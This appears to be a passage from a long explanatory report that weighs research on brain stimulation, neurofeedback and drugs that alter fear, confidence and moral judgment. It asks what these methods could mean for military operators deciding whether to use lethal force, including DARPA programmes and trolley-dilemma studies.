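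The Massachusetts researchers then used SUBNETS money to build a closed-loop version. Mass General describes an algorithm that decodes brain activity and guides stimulation of the internal capsule, a bundle of nerve fibres deep in the brain. In epilepsy patients, stimulation timed to lapses in control changed performance more than stimulation on a preset schedule. The patients responded faster but no more accurately, although they were already right more than 95% of the time. Even if such a device helped an operator override a habit, these experiments don't show that it would help her recognize when she should.

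### A complete loop in one patient

UCSF researchers later built a complete loop for mood, in a 36-year-old woman who had suffered from severe depression since childhood. Neither drugs nor electroconvulsive therapy had helped her. Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, describe the procedure:

1. Surgeons implanted ten temporary electrodes. For ten days, researchers recorded her brain activity and tried stimulating different places, while she filled in symptom scales 335 times.
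2. The researchers looked for a signal that distinguished her worse periods from her better ones. Fast "gamma" activity in the amygdala did so with 77% accuracy.
3. They chose where to stimulate. Current in the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, an area involved in reward, improved her symptoms in 11 of 13 trials.
4. Surgeons removed the temporary electrodes and, in a second operation, implanted a permanent device. One of its leads recorded from the amygdala and the other delivered current to the chosen site.
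5. Whenever gamma activity crossed a threshold, the device delivered six seconds of weak current. The researchers limited it to 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes in total.

Her score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days of treatment. Several months later it fell below 10, which counts as remission.

During the mapping stage, the team had found that stimulating different sites relieved different symptoms. According to UCSF's *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021), they could reduce the patient's anxiety, raise her energy or restore her sense of pleasure. These effects are the closest the work came to adjusting a single emotion, and they were found in one patient with severe depression.

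The patient could not feel the current at the setting the team chose. When they doubled the current or changed the contacts, she could feel it, and on some trials her symptoms responded less well. Kamieński's concern that people might not know when a closed-loop device had intervened therefore already applies to a medical implant. Not feeling the current was an advantage for this patient, because she would otherwise have noticed hundreds of bursts a day.

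The implant could not separate her depression from her anxiety. The number of times it detected the gamma signal accounted for 59% of the variation in her depression ratings and 52% of the variation in her anxiety ratings. The signal also did not indicate why she was anxious, so a similar device in an operator could respond to a well-founded worry about a target as if it were a symptom.

It is also unclear how much she gained from having the current respond to her brain activity. The device detected the signal 468 times on an average day, with a standard deviation of 206, so it often reached its daily limit of 300. If the daily counts followed a bell curve, it reached the limit on about four days in five. On those days she received the same total dose, and only its timing depended on her brain activity. The team didn't test whether a preset schedule would have worked as well. They call the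 study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the clinicians sometimes knew what stimulation she was receiving.

Marks reports in *Treating Severe Depression With On-Demand Brain Stimulation* that the National Institutes of Health, the Ray and Dagmar Dolby Family Fund and other philanthropy funded this patient's treatment. Edward Chang, the neurosurgeon who led the collection of patient data for the mood decoder, was one of the researchers. SUBNETS had helped start a line of research that civilian funders then paid to develop into a treatment, as DARPA had hoped.

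### STRENGTHEN and people who are not ill

DARPA's next major programme on emotion included healthy people from the outset. The agency's funding announcement, *Strengthening Resilient Emotions and Nimble Cognition Through Engineering Neuroplasticity (STRENGTHEN)* (2022), cites military suicides as the motive. It reports that more than 30,000 serving personnel and veterans had killed themselves since September 2001, four times the number who died in military operations over the same period. It adds that most service members who die by suicide have no history of a mental health disorder. Treating only people with a diagnosis would therefore miss most of those at risk.

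The programme aimed to strengthen cognitive flexibility and emotion regulation, two abilities that may protect people from traumatic stress. Cognitive flexibility is the ability to switch between two ideas as the situation requires. Emotion regulation means using a strategy, conscious or not, to "start, stop, or otherwise modulate the trajectory of an emotion".

Research teams had to model the brain networks behind these abilities in each participant, then try to change them. DARPA required teams to combine at least one activity, such as therapy, meditation or exercise, with at least one external intervention, such as magnetic stimulation, ultrasound or a drug like ketamine. The plan covered people in treatment for suicidal thoughts, people with a recent history of mental illness, and generally healthy people who might feel noticeably anxious or low but had no recent diagnosis. Teams could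 recruit soldiers or veterans but did not have to.

The full plan would take 42 months, though DARPA did not guarantee funding beyond the first 18. Proposals were due in January 2023, so a team that started that year and completed every phase would finish between mid-2026 and mid-2027. DARPA asked for proof-of-concept studies, with large controlled trials to follow.

STRENGTHEN could help or harm an operator's judgment. The crew of the Vincennes kept believing that an airliner was attacking them, and greater flexibility might have helped them consider another explanation. Better emotion regulation could also help an analyst consider an uncomfortable possibility long enough to check it. But if she habitually stopped unease before she was aware of it, she would be in much the same position as she is with the headset. DARPA asked teams to measure health outcomes such as well-being, symptoms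 and suicidal thoughts, which can't show whether an operator's judgment improved or worsened.

### Learning faster and connecting without surgery

Two other DARPA programmes sought to improve the performance of healthy personnel, but neither aimed to regulate emotion. Targeted Neuroplasticity Training, whose research teams started work in 2017, explored whether stimulating nerves in the body could speed up learning. Mantellassi and Madziwa list foreign languages, marksmanship and telling targets apart among the skills that armed forces hope to teach faster with neurotechnology. An operator who became better at telling targets apart would have a higher d′, and so could make fewer errors of both kinds without a change in her emotions.

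DARPA's Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme sought a brain-computer interface that healthy service members could use without surgery, for tasks such as controlling drones. DARPA announced six research teams in 2019. A device that could send precise signals into the brain without surgery would also remove a major obstacle to modulating emotions.

### RAND, NATO and China

Policy studies discuss the idea that commanders might regulate soldiers' emotions from a distance, but as a scenario, not an existing project. Mantellassi and Madziwa describe how a commander could use a soldier's implant to release chemicals or stimulate the brain, influencing the soldier's emotions and decisions. They support this with *One Team, One Fight*, a 2025 report from RAND, an American research institute that advises the US military. They cite RAND's 2020 assessment of brain-computer interfaces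 for other possibilities, such as helping soldiers cope with fast-moving data, speeding up training and letting troops communicate silently.

A 2024 NATO technical report on neuroenhancement is cited as the source for the more modest proposal to monitor soldiers for strain. Monitoring would not require a commander to control anyone's feelings, but an automatic system that responded to strain with stimulation instead of rest would be regulating an emotion to keep someone working.

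The evidence about China is thinner. Mantellassi and Madziwa report that military research institutions there have benefited from national efforts such as the China Brain Project. That money could support anything from prosthetic limbs to drone control, so it is not evidence of a programme on soldiers' emotions.

Armed forces might also select operators who are already calm. Mantellassi and Madziwa say brain scans could be used to find recruits who tolerate stress well or are more willing to take risks, an idea they trace to a 2009 US National Research Council report. Selecting recruits this way would require no implants or stimulation, but it could screen out some of the people most likely to hesitate.

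### From patients to operators

Surgery is the most obvious barrier to using these methods on healthy operators. The epilepsy patients already needed electrodes, and the woman in the UCSF trial had run out of other treatments. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called implanting several deep electrodes "a traumatic invasive procedure". The expert thought brain scans or EEG might eventually replace it for matching patients to treatments. Patients would then avoid the first operation but still need the second, to implant the permanent device.

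Researchers are also developing closed-loop systems that work through the scalp. *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, a review of the field, describes devices that monitor a slower brain rhythm called theta and strengthen it with weak alternating current when the user faces a demanding task. Widge and colleagues had found that deep brain stimulation strengthened the same rhythm during their digit task. But the scalp systems aim to improve attention. Using them to copy the UCSF treatment would be harder, because its signal came from the amygdala, which is too deep for scalp electrodes to record well.

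Calibration would be difficult even without surgery. The UCSF team needed ten days and hundreds of ratings to find a signal in a patient whose symptoms came and went on their own. To calibrate a device for fear or moral distress, researchers would have to provoke those feelings repeatedly, probably in simulated strikes, and ask the operator to rate them. A signal that tracked distress in a simulation might not track it when real people were on the screen. It might also drift over time, which Scangos and colleagues list as a question for further work.

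The patients' initial condition also matters. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex lifted mood only in people who were depressed, and the link between low mood and the amygdala and hippocampus did not appear in people with little anxiety. This gives some reason to expect weaker effects in healthy operators. But the participants without depression felt reasonably well at the time, so their results are limited evidence of how stimulation would affect a healthy person who suddenly becomes afraid. Researchers also have little basis for predicting how any particular person would respond, because the decoding study had only seven patients, the Massachusetts experiment had 14, and the complete mood loop was tested in one.

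Even without a programme to enhance healthy soldiers, someone with an implant could still take part in decisions to use lethal force, because SUBNETS aimed to treat serving personnel as well as veterans. Suppose the analyst had severe depression, received an implant like the one in the UCSF trial, and recovered enough for the military to let her return to work. The implant would keep delivering current during her shifts without her feeling it. Recovery might well make her a better judge of targets than she was while ill. But her doctors would have adjusted the device to treat her symptoms, and they would not know whether it had also changed how she reacts to a passenger who might be a child.

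## Can fear and doubt be turned down in healthy people?

Most evidence about changing fear or doubt in healthy people comes from nonsurgical methods. The best studied is neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their own brain activity. An operator can finish the training days or weeks before a shift and wears no device while deciding whether to use lethal force.

### Neurofeedback on a military base

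The experiment closest to military life took place on a training base in Israel. In *Electrical fingerprint of the amygdala guides neurofeedback training for stress resilience*, Keynan, Cohen and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 180 healthy people in a stressful military training programme to three groups. One group had six sessions of neurofeedback aimed at the amygdala, another had neurofeedback based on a different EEG signal, and the third had none. According to Young (2019), in *Neurofeedback for soldiers*, the participants were soldiers in combat training.

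Because scalp electrodes cannot record the amygdala well, the team used an indirect estimate. Fruchtman-Steinbok, Keynan and colleagues (2021), in *Amygdala electrical-finger-print (AmygEFP) NeuroFeedback guided by individually-tailored Trauma script*, explain how their laboratory built it. Researchers recorded people's EEG while a scanner measured activity in the amygdala. A machine-learning algorithm then worked out which EEG frequencies, at which time delays, best predicted the scanner's reading. The delays matter because blood oxygen changes a few seconds after nerve activity does. The result is a grid of weights for the signal from a single electrode towards the back of the head:

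estimated amygdala activity = sum, over all delays and frequencies, of (weight × strength of that frequency at that delay).

Suppose the formula used only two frequencies, with a weight of 0.5 for the faster one and −0.2 for the slower. If the faster one had a strength of 4 and the slower one a strength of 5, the estimate would be 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. If the slower one rose to 8, the estimate would fall to 0.4. A person could therefore lower the estimate by changing rhythms that usually accompany amygdala activity, without changing that activity.

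To check for this, the researchers confirmed in new volunteers that the estimate followed the scanner's reading. After the training on the base, they also asked soldiers in a scanner to lower their amygdala activity directly. Those who had trained with the amygdala estimate did this better than those who had received no neurofeedback. The abstract doesn't compare them with soldiers who had practised on the other EEG signal, so some of the advantage may come from practising neurofeedback of any kind.

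The amygdala group also improved on two psychological measures compared with the control groups. They scored lower for alexithymia, which is difficulty recognizing and describing one's own feelings, and they were faster at an emotional Stroop task, in which people must respond to one feature of what they see despite distracting emotional content. Keynan and colleagues took both as signs that the soldiers were coping better with stress, and hope such training could prevent psychiatric illness.

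Neither measure involves a decision to use force. A faster response on the Stroop task could mean that an analyst would be less distracted by a frightening image, or that she would give less weight to something in it that should worry her. The fall in alexithymia is more encouraging, because someone who becomes better at recognizing her feelings has not simply become numb. An analyst who can tell that she is uneasy about the passenger, and not just tired, is better able to ask for another minute.

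### Calming the amygdala without relieving fear

Lowering amygdala activity helps a frightened person only if it changes how she feels or behaves. Two trials in people with PTSD tested for such changes more directly than the study of soldiers did.

Fruchtman-Steinbok and colleagues used the same EEG estimate with 59 patients, of whom 40 completed the trial. Patients first tried to turn down the volume of a jazz recording or calm an animated crowd in a hospital waiting room, using any mental strategy they liked. Some then trained with a recording of their own traumatic experience, which became quieter as the estimate fell. During training, patients lowered the estimate by about half a standard deviation on average, and those who trained with their own story had fewer symptoms afterwards. But the control group received no neurofeedback, so patients' expectations of benefit could explain part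 of any improvement over that group.

*Amygdala downregulation training using fMRI neurofeedback in post-traumatic stress disorder* (Zhao, Duek and colleagues, 2023) used a sham treatment to control for expectations. In a scanner, 14 patients listened to accounts of their own traumas, then tried to lower their amygdala activity while watching a live measure of it. Another 11 did the same but watched a recording of someone else's signal. Neither the patients nor the psychologists who rated their symptoms knew who was in which group.

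Thirty days later, the patients who had received real feedback were better than the sham group at lowering their amygdala activity, by almost one standard deviation, partly because the sham group had become worse at it. Symptoms improved in both groups, with no statistically significant difference between them. The sham group had improved slightly more at 30 days, but by 60 days scores on a standard PTSD scale had fallen by 13.3 points with real feedback and 9.4 with sham feedback. The patients who gained the most control over the amygdala were not the ones whose symptoms improved the most.

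Both groups had repeatedly listened to their own traumatic memories, which is itself a form of therapy and may have helped them equally. The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Michelle Hampson, one of the researchers, says in *Neurofeedback training can help patients with PTSD control their amygdala reactivity* (Dolan, 2023) that the trial "does not provide evidence of clinical efficacy". A military programme that treated a lower amygdala signal as proof of less fear could meet its target for the signal and leave operators as frightened as before.

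### Training a response without the person knowing

Participants in the studies described so far knew that they were trying to calm themselves. Decoded neurofeedback does not require that knowledge. Researchers train a classifier, software that sorts data into categories, to recognize the pattern of brain activity that goes with seeing or feeling a particular thing. They then reward the person whenever that pattern appears, without saying what it stands for.

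Koizumi, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity*, used the method on 17 healthy people:

1. Participants looked at red and green stripes in a scanner. From activity in the visual cortex, a classifier learned to tell which colour they were seeing, and was right 72% of the time.
2. The researchers made both colours frightening by pairing them with uncomfortable electric shocks. Both then made participants sweat more, which the researchers measured as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity.
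3. On each of the next three days, participants saw only grey stripes. The researchers asked them to use any mental strategy to make a disc on the screen grow, and paid them more for a larger disc. The disc grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for one of the two colours, say red.
4. The day after the last session, the researchers gave a few unannounced shocks to revive the fear, then showed both colours again.

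Red now produced weaker responses than green in the skin and the amygdala. In effect, the brain's pattern for red had become associated with money instead of shocks, although participants had seen nothing red during the training. They had only slight control over the pattern. The classifier's estimate of the likelihood that they were producing it was 50% (chance) on the first day, 59% on the second and 57% on the third.

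When asked afterwards which colour had been the target, 62.5% of participants answered correctly. In such a small group, that is statistically indistinguishable from chance, but a few of them may have suspected the right colour.

Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears*, extended the method to fears that people already had. They recruited 17 people who were highly afraid of at least two kinds of animal, such as snakes and spiders, and used one kind as the target and another as a control. To train the classifier without frightening the person, they used data from 29 other people. All of them had looked at 3,600 pictures from 40 categories. By matching how two people's brains responded to 39 of the categories, the researchers could predict how the brain of the person they wanted to train would respond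 to the remaining one, such as spiders. Classifiers built from other people's data were right 82% of the time, compared with 72% for those built from a person's own data.

After five sessions, participants' skin and amygdala responses to the target animal had fallen, but their responses to the control animal had not. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which animal was the target. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues accept that they changed a bodily response to threat, which may not be the same as the feeling of fear.

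A later trial supports this. In *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias*, Cushing, Lau and colleagues (2024) treated people with diagnosed phobias of at least two animals. The pandemic and the end of their funding left them with 18 people to analyse instead of the planned 30. As they had predicted, the amygdala's response to pictures of the target animal fell more than its response to pictures of the control animal, but participants rated the pictures as no less frightening than before.

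Even the amygdala result is uncertain. The response fell by 0.60 units for the target animal and by 0.43 for the control, so most of the decline may have come from seeing the pictures a second time. The skin measurements could not resolve this, because the nine people with complete data had shown no detectable skin response to their phobias to begin with.

Participants did respond faster after the training. In one task, they had to judge quickly whether an animal would fit in their hand. Before the training, animals they feared slowed them down. Afterwards, they were 76 milliseconds faster with the target animal and 43 milliseconds faster with the control, though the difference between those gains narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, an analyst might pause for less time while still reporting the same unease.

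A larger trial should provide more evidence on felt fear. UCLA's *Unconscious Reduction of Fear Through Decoded Neuro-reinforcement* includes fear ratings and willingness to approach the feared animal among its outcomes, with a follow-up four weeks after the training. It was recruiting 60 participants in October 2025, according to DecenTrialz, a trial listing site.

Decoded neurofeedback raises a concern that the analyst's headset does not, because the trainer chooses which category of image loses its effect, while the headset responds to anxiety of any kind. Researchers have done this with stripes, snakes and spiders, to help people with phobias. In principle, someone could choose images of children or wounded people, and the trainee might not know. *Neurofeedback*, a 2024 paper on the technique's potential for abuse, describes a related experiment in which training made people like or dislike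 particular faces more without changing their view of other faces.

### Confidence without accuracy

Koizumi and colleagues' laboratory in Japan has also used the method to change how much doubt people feel. In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (2016), Cortese, Amano and colleagues showed people a cloud of moving dots and asked whether the dots were drifting left or right. People were right about three times in four, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each answer.

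A classifier learned to distinguish high from low confidence using activity in frontal and parietal brain areas. Ten people then trained for two days to produce the high-confidence pattern and two days to produce the low-confidence one, at least a week apart. Half started with the high-confidence pattern and half with the low. As in the fear experiments, participants were only trying to enlarge a disc, and they could not tell afterwards which training had come first.

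Confidence rose after nine of the ten high-confidence courses and fell after seven of the ten low-confidence ones. If confidence had been equally likely to rise or fall after each course, a result at least this consistent would occur about 0.6% of the time. In the first week, the high-confidence training raised confidence ratings by about 0.37 points, or roughly 20%. The low-confidence training had about a third as much effect, so confidence was easier to raise than to lower. Accuracy did not change after either type of training.

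The high-confidence training raised people's confidence mainly in their wrong answers, and their ratings became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The low-confidence training did not clearly have the opposite effect. Cortese and colleagues suggest that confidence in a wrong answer is easier to shift because it rests on a weaker and noisier impression.

Suppose an analyst judges 100 targeting proposals, gets 75 right, and takes a second look whenever she feels unsure. Before training, she feels unsure about 15 of her 25 mistakes and 20 of her 75 correct judgments. After training, those numbers fall to 10 and 19. Her first judgments are as accurate as before, so an accuracy test would show no harm, but she now lets five more mistakes through without a second look.

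The evidence for this effect comes from ten people judging dots, and the experimenter knew which training each was receiving. Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the same data in *Decoded fMRI neurofeedback can induce bidirectional confidence changes within single participants*, so their paper is not a replication. Independent confirmation is hard to obtain. Cortese, Tanaka and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments* that only a few research groups had been able to run such experiments. Olza, Santana and Soto (2025) cite cost, time and wide differences in how well people learn as continuing obstacles in *DecNefLab*.

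Cheaper equipment may remove some of these obstacles. Zeng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Improving interference control without conflict exposure*, tracked blood oxygen in the front of the brain without a scanner, using sensors that shine near-infrared light through the scalp. The researchers, most of them at a Chinese military medical university, trained healthy medical students for 25 minutes a day over three days. In a double-blind comparison, the 20 who used a full classifier became better at ignoring misleading information than the 25 who used a deliberately weakened one. The task was to name the ink colour of words that spelled other colours, so the result concerns attention, not fear or doubt. But the researchers suggest the method could also treat phobias and PTSD.

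### Stimulation and drugs

Stimulation from outside the head can also change confidence without changing accuracy. Cortese and colleagues review experiments with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the scalp sends magnetic pulses into the brain. In one experiment, pulses to the prefrontal cortex made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy without affecting the accuracy itself. In another, pulses to the frontmost part of the brain made confidence a better guide. If both results hold, stimulation could either weaken an operator's doubt when she needs it or make her doubt more useful, depending on which part of the brain is stimulated.

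Evidence from soldiers is harder to interpret. Kamieński describes a study in which electrical stimulation improved active-duty soldiers' attention, reaction time and accuracy but also made them take more risks. An operator affected this way might become better at telling fighters from civilians and also more willing to strike when unsure. The soldiers could have taken more risks because they felt less fear, felt less doubt or were more attracted to reward, and each cause would call for a different safeguard.

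Kamieński acknowledges serious weaknesses in the research. Most experiments involve small groups and only a few sessions, and laboratories use different devices and settings. One meta-analysis, which pooled earlier results, found that electrical stimulation improves working memory, but another found no effect. The effects may also depend on skill. In one case he cites, stimulation made novice jazz musicians more creative but hindered experienced ones, so results from student volunteers may not apply to an analyst with ten years' experience.

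Drugs are less selective because they act throughout the nervous system. Zhao and colleagues note that MDMA appears to help people with PTSD recall their traumas by reducing amygdala activity, but its effect on patients is little evidence of how a healthy operator would respond. With the drugs that some military aircrews use against fatigue, the question is whether a person who feels more awake also becomes overconfident.

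To find out whether a drug makes people overconfident, researchers would need to record how often people were right and how sure they said they felt, with and without the drug. Tests of alertness cannot answer that question. If a pilot's accuracy rose from 70% to 75% while his average confidence rose from 70% to 85%, the drug would have improved his judgment but also made him overconfident. A commander who looked only at accuracy would approve of the drug, even though the pilot would be less likely to check for mistakes.

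### Size, duration and separate control

The measured effects on fear responses are moderate. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues reported that the amygdala's response fell by 0.62 standard deviations and skin conductance by 0.55. They cite similar figures for exposure therapy, in which patients confront what they fear. The difference in skin response that Koizumi and colleagues found works out at about 0.64.

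These figures are probably too high. In a study that compares 17 people with themselves, an average difference must reach about 0.51 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The study would usually have missed a smaller effect, and would have overestimated one that reached significance by chance. The study of soldiers had many more participants, but it measured outcomes less closely related to fear during a dangerous decision.

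How long the changes last varies. Koizumi and colleagues tested people the day after training, and Cushing and colleagues did no later follow-up. In *fMRI neurofeedback facilitates anxiety regulation in females with spider phobia*, an earlier experiment with conventional neurofeedback, trained participants were less anxious immediately afterwards, but their advantage over the control group was not significant and had disappeared at follow-up. After a week, the students in the near-infrared experiment still had an advantage, though a smaller one, and the people who trained their confidence kept about 83% of the change. Cortese and colleagues cite a decoded neurofeedback experiment in which a learned association between colour and orientation lasted three to five months.

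Such persistence would be useful in treating a phobia, but it could be a problem if an operator's training turned out to be a mistake. In the confidence experiment, the second course of training, in the opposite direction, had only about a fifth of the effect of the first. An armed force that made its analysts too confident might not be able to reverse the change by training them the other way.

It remains unclear whether someone could reduce an operator's fear without reducing her doubt, because none of the experiments measured both fear and people's confidence in their judgments. The experiments do show that training can change one measure more than a related one. Training weakened the response to one feared animal more than to another, changed bodily responses without changing felt fear, and raised confidence without raising accuracy.

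When Cantelon and colleagues threatened soldiers with electric shocks, the soldiers became less confident in their decisions to shoot, so reducing an operator's fear might also reduce her doubt. That would help if fear had made her doubt a sound judgment, but it would do harm if the judgment was wrong. To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to reduce fear, measure both fear and confidence, and let participants take a second look before they decide.

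## Does changing emotion change moral judgment?

Even an operator who is calm and sure of her facts may still have to decide whether a strike would be wrong. Psychologists have studied how emotion affects such judgments mainly with sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. They have given these dilemmas to people with brain damage and to volunteers who had taken a drug or received electrical stimulation. Weakening emotion sometimes made people more willing to accept the harm and sometimes made them less willing.

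### The switch and the footbridge

*How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) describes the best-known pair of dilemmas. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers. In one version, you can flip a switch to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one worker. In the other, you are standing on a footbridge next to a large man, and you can stop the trolley by pushing him in front of it. Either action kills one person and saves five, but people are much less likely to approve of pushing the man.

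Since the numbers are the same, something else must explain the difference. One influential explanation is that pushing a man to his death provokes a stronger emotional reaction than flipping a switch. Researchers call dilemmas like the footbridge "personal" and dilemmas like the switch "impersonal". They call an answer "utilitarian" if it accepts the harm because doing so saves more people, and "deontological" if it rejects the harm as wrong in itself.

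These labels describe answers, not the thinking behind them. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* points out that a person can give a utilitarian answer by overriding a strong emotional reaction or by having a weak one. A commander who agonized before approving a strike would get the same score as one who approved it and felt nothing.

### Brain damage that weakens guilt and empathy

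In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps generate emotion. The patients had normal general intelligence but showed very little empathy, embarrassment or guilt. The researchers compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

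The patients answered impersonal dilemmas much as everyone else did. In personal dilemmas, they accepted harm more often, and the whole difference came from 13 hard cases, such as smothering one's own baby to save a group of people. Their odds of accepting the harm in these cases were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. If a healthy person accepted it 40% of the time, a patient would accept it about 76% of the time. In eight easier cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every patient rejected the act.

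Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and for saving lives, and relied on those rules when they had no emotional reaction to guide them. An operator with similarly weak social emotions might pass an exam on the laws of war and refuse to take part in an obvious atrocity, yet accept more deaths in a hard case than her colleagues would.

A lack of guilt may not be the only cause of the dilemma results, because the damage also did more than weaken emotion. Patients like these can be irritable when provoked, and in an earlier experiment they rejected unfair offers of money unusually often, apparently out of anger. A later review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, reports that they also tend to judge actions by their outcomes and neglect what the person intended.

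Results from patients with a different injury provide some support for the emotional explanation. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports that people with damage to the hippocampus were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person. Their skin responses also indicated more emotional arousal during the task.

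### Lorazepam and propranolol

Lorazepam, a common anti-anxiety drug, strengthens the effect of a brain chemical that inhibits nerve activity. In 2013, Perkins and colleagues reported that the drug made people more willing to endorse direct harm in personal dilemmas, with a larger effect at a higher dose. The effect occurred whether the harm served the greater good or only the person's own interests, so the drug did not simply make people better at weighing lives.

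Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, repeated the test with 41 healthy young adults, who each took half a milligram of lorazepam on one day and a placebo on another. In personal dilemmas, their endorsement of harm rose from 33.6% on the placebo to 40.3% on lorazepam. In impersonal dilemmas, it fell from 63.9% to 48.3%, though that drop could have been chance. In a second experiment, with 31 people, the drug affected what participants thought they themselves could do more than what they thought someone else could do.

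In a later study from the same laboratory, *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments*, Martinez, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave the same dose to 81 people. The drug did not significantly change how much they blamed or praised characters in short animations, how sensitive they said they were to injustice, or how quickly they associated immoral acts with negative words. None of these tasks involved choosing between two harms, so the results don't contradict the earlier ones. Lorazepam may weaken people's reluctance to act against their moral opinions without changing the opinions themselves.

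Propranolol, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and anxiety, blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline, a chemical that raises the heart rate and prepares the body for action. In *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement*, Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2013) gave 40 healthy volunteers either 40 milligrams of propranolol or a placebo. They expected the drug to make people more willing to accept harm, because it would reduce the arousal that supposedly holds them back, but it made them less willing.

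Instead, volunteers who had taken propranolol judged harm in personal dilemmas less acceptable, by about 0.72 standard deviations. Their hearts had slowed, but they reported no change in mood. They also answered faster and more decisively. Terbeck and colleagues think the drug may have increased people's aversion to harming others, since other research has found that propranolol reduces aggression.

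This result is less certain than the size of the effect suggests. It only just reached statistical significance, and the drug didn't change whether people said they would carry out the harmful act themselves, though most were already unwilling, so their willingness had little room to fall. In the thesis *Psychopharmacology of moral and social judgments*, a drug that boosts noradrenaline did not have the opposite effects to propranolol, although increased arousal might be expected to make people more permissive if reduced arousal makes them stricter.

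### Citalopram and differences between people

Citalopram, an antidepressant, prolongs the action of serotonin in the brain. Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave it to 24 healthy volunteers, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service. On separate occasions, the volunteers also took a placebo and a drug that acts on noradrenaline. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which.

Citalopram made people less likely to endorse harming one person to save many, but only in personal dilemmas. Siegel and Crockett report that almost the entire effect came from volunteers who scored high on a test of empathy. If the same is true of operators, a drug could make one analyst more reluctant to approve a strike and have no effect on her colleague, and a study that reported only the average would not show this difference.

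These drugs may shift moral judgment in different directions because they affect different emotions. Siegel and Crockett review an experiment in which disgust made people less willing to endorse harm and anger made them more willing. A treatment that reduced an operator's anger might therefore make her more careful, while one that reduced her horror at killing might make her less careful, and she could feel calmer in both cases.

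The wording of the question also matters. Pastötter and colleagues found that people put in a negative mood were more likely to say no when asked whether it was permissible to harm one person to save many. But they were also more likely to say no when asked whether it was permissible *not* to harm that person. Their mood seems to have made them reject whatever the researchers proposed. An analyst in that mood might turn down a request to approve a strike, and also a suggestion to abort one already under way.

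### Electrical stimulation

Healthy people can also receive a weak direct current through the scalp. Researchers usually expect it to make brain tissue more excitable under one electrode, the anode, and less excitable under the other, the cathode.

The results for sacrificial dilemmas are hard to reconcile. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Left Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Shifts Preference* (Kuehne, Heimrath and colleagues, 2015) reports that people gave fewer utilitarian answers when stimulation excited an area of the left frontal lobe that supports deliberate reasoning. *tDCS Over DLPFC Leads to Less Utilitarian Response in Moral-Personal Judgment* reports the same effect when stimulation inhibited that area and excited its counterpart on the right. Exciting the right side may have caused the second result, but then it is unclear what the left side contributes.

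In *Selective changes in moral judgment by noninvasive brain stimulation of the medial prefrontal cortex*, people who received excitatory stimulation of the middle of the frontal lobes gave more utilitarian answers than people who received inhibitory stimulation, but only in dilemmas like the switch. This result was also surprising. Damage to that area makes people more utilitarian in personal dilemmas, so one might expect excitation to make them less so.

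There is more evidence about the emotions themselves. *On the possibility to modulate psychopathic traits via non-invasive brain stimulation* (Camara, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) pools 64 studies of magnetic and electrical stimulation that measured guilt, helpfulness and empathy (sharing another person's feelings). Excitatory stimulation raised scores by about 0.33 standard deviations, which puts the average stimulated person above roughly 63% of the comparison group. Inhibitory direct current lowered scores by 0.43 standard deviations, but inhibitory magnetic stimulation had no clear effect.

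More than 90% of the studies tested healthy adults. That is a weakness for Camara and colleagues, who are interested in treating psychopathy, but it makes the findings more relevant to operators. They also cite experiments in which inhibiting the lower and middle parts of the frontal lobes reduced people's guilt and made them more willing to harm others. This is the closest match in healthy people to what Koenigs and colleagues found in patients, and it gives some support to the fear that a device could make killing easier. However, the pooled studies used many different methods, so their average can't predict what a particular headset would do.

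### From dilemmas to targeting

None of these experiments tested soldiers deciding whether to use force. The participants were patients or civilian volunteers, many of them students. They had no training in the law of armed conflict and no responsibility for the result. According to IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, the researchers who tested the patients with frontal brain damage warned that their findings could not predict how people would act in real situations.

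Terbeck and colleagues asked volunteers whether each act was acceptable and whether they would do it. The correlation between the two answers was 0.53, so one accounted for only about 28% of the variance in the other. What a person calls acceptable in a questionnaire is probably linked even more weakly to what they do on duty.

Medical News Today describes a 2015 experiment by Crockett and colleagues in which people could earn money by accepting real, painful electric shocks for themselves or for someone else. Most were more willing to take the shocks themselves than to give them to the other person. A drug that raises dopamine weakened this concern for the other person. The University of Oxford quotes Crockett as saying that commonly prescribed psychiatric drugs "influence moral decisions in healthy people". But the participants were harming others for money, whereas an operator acts under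 orders and for reasons she may think are good.

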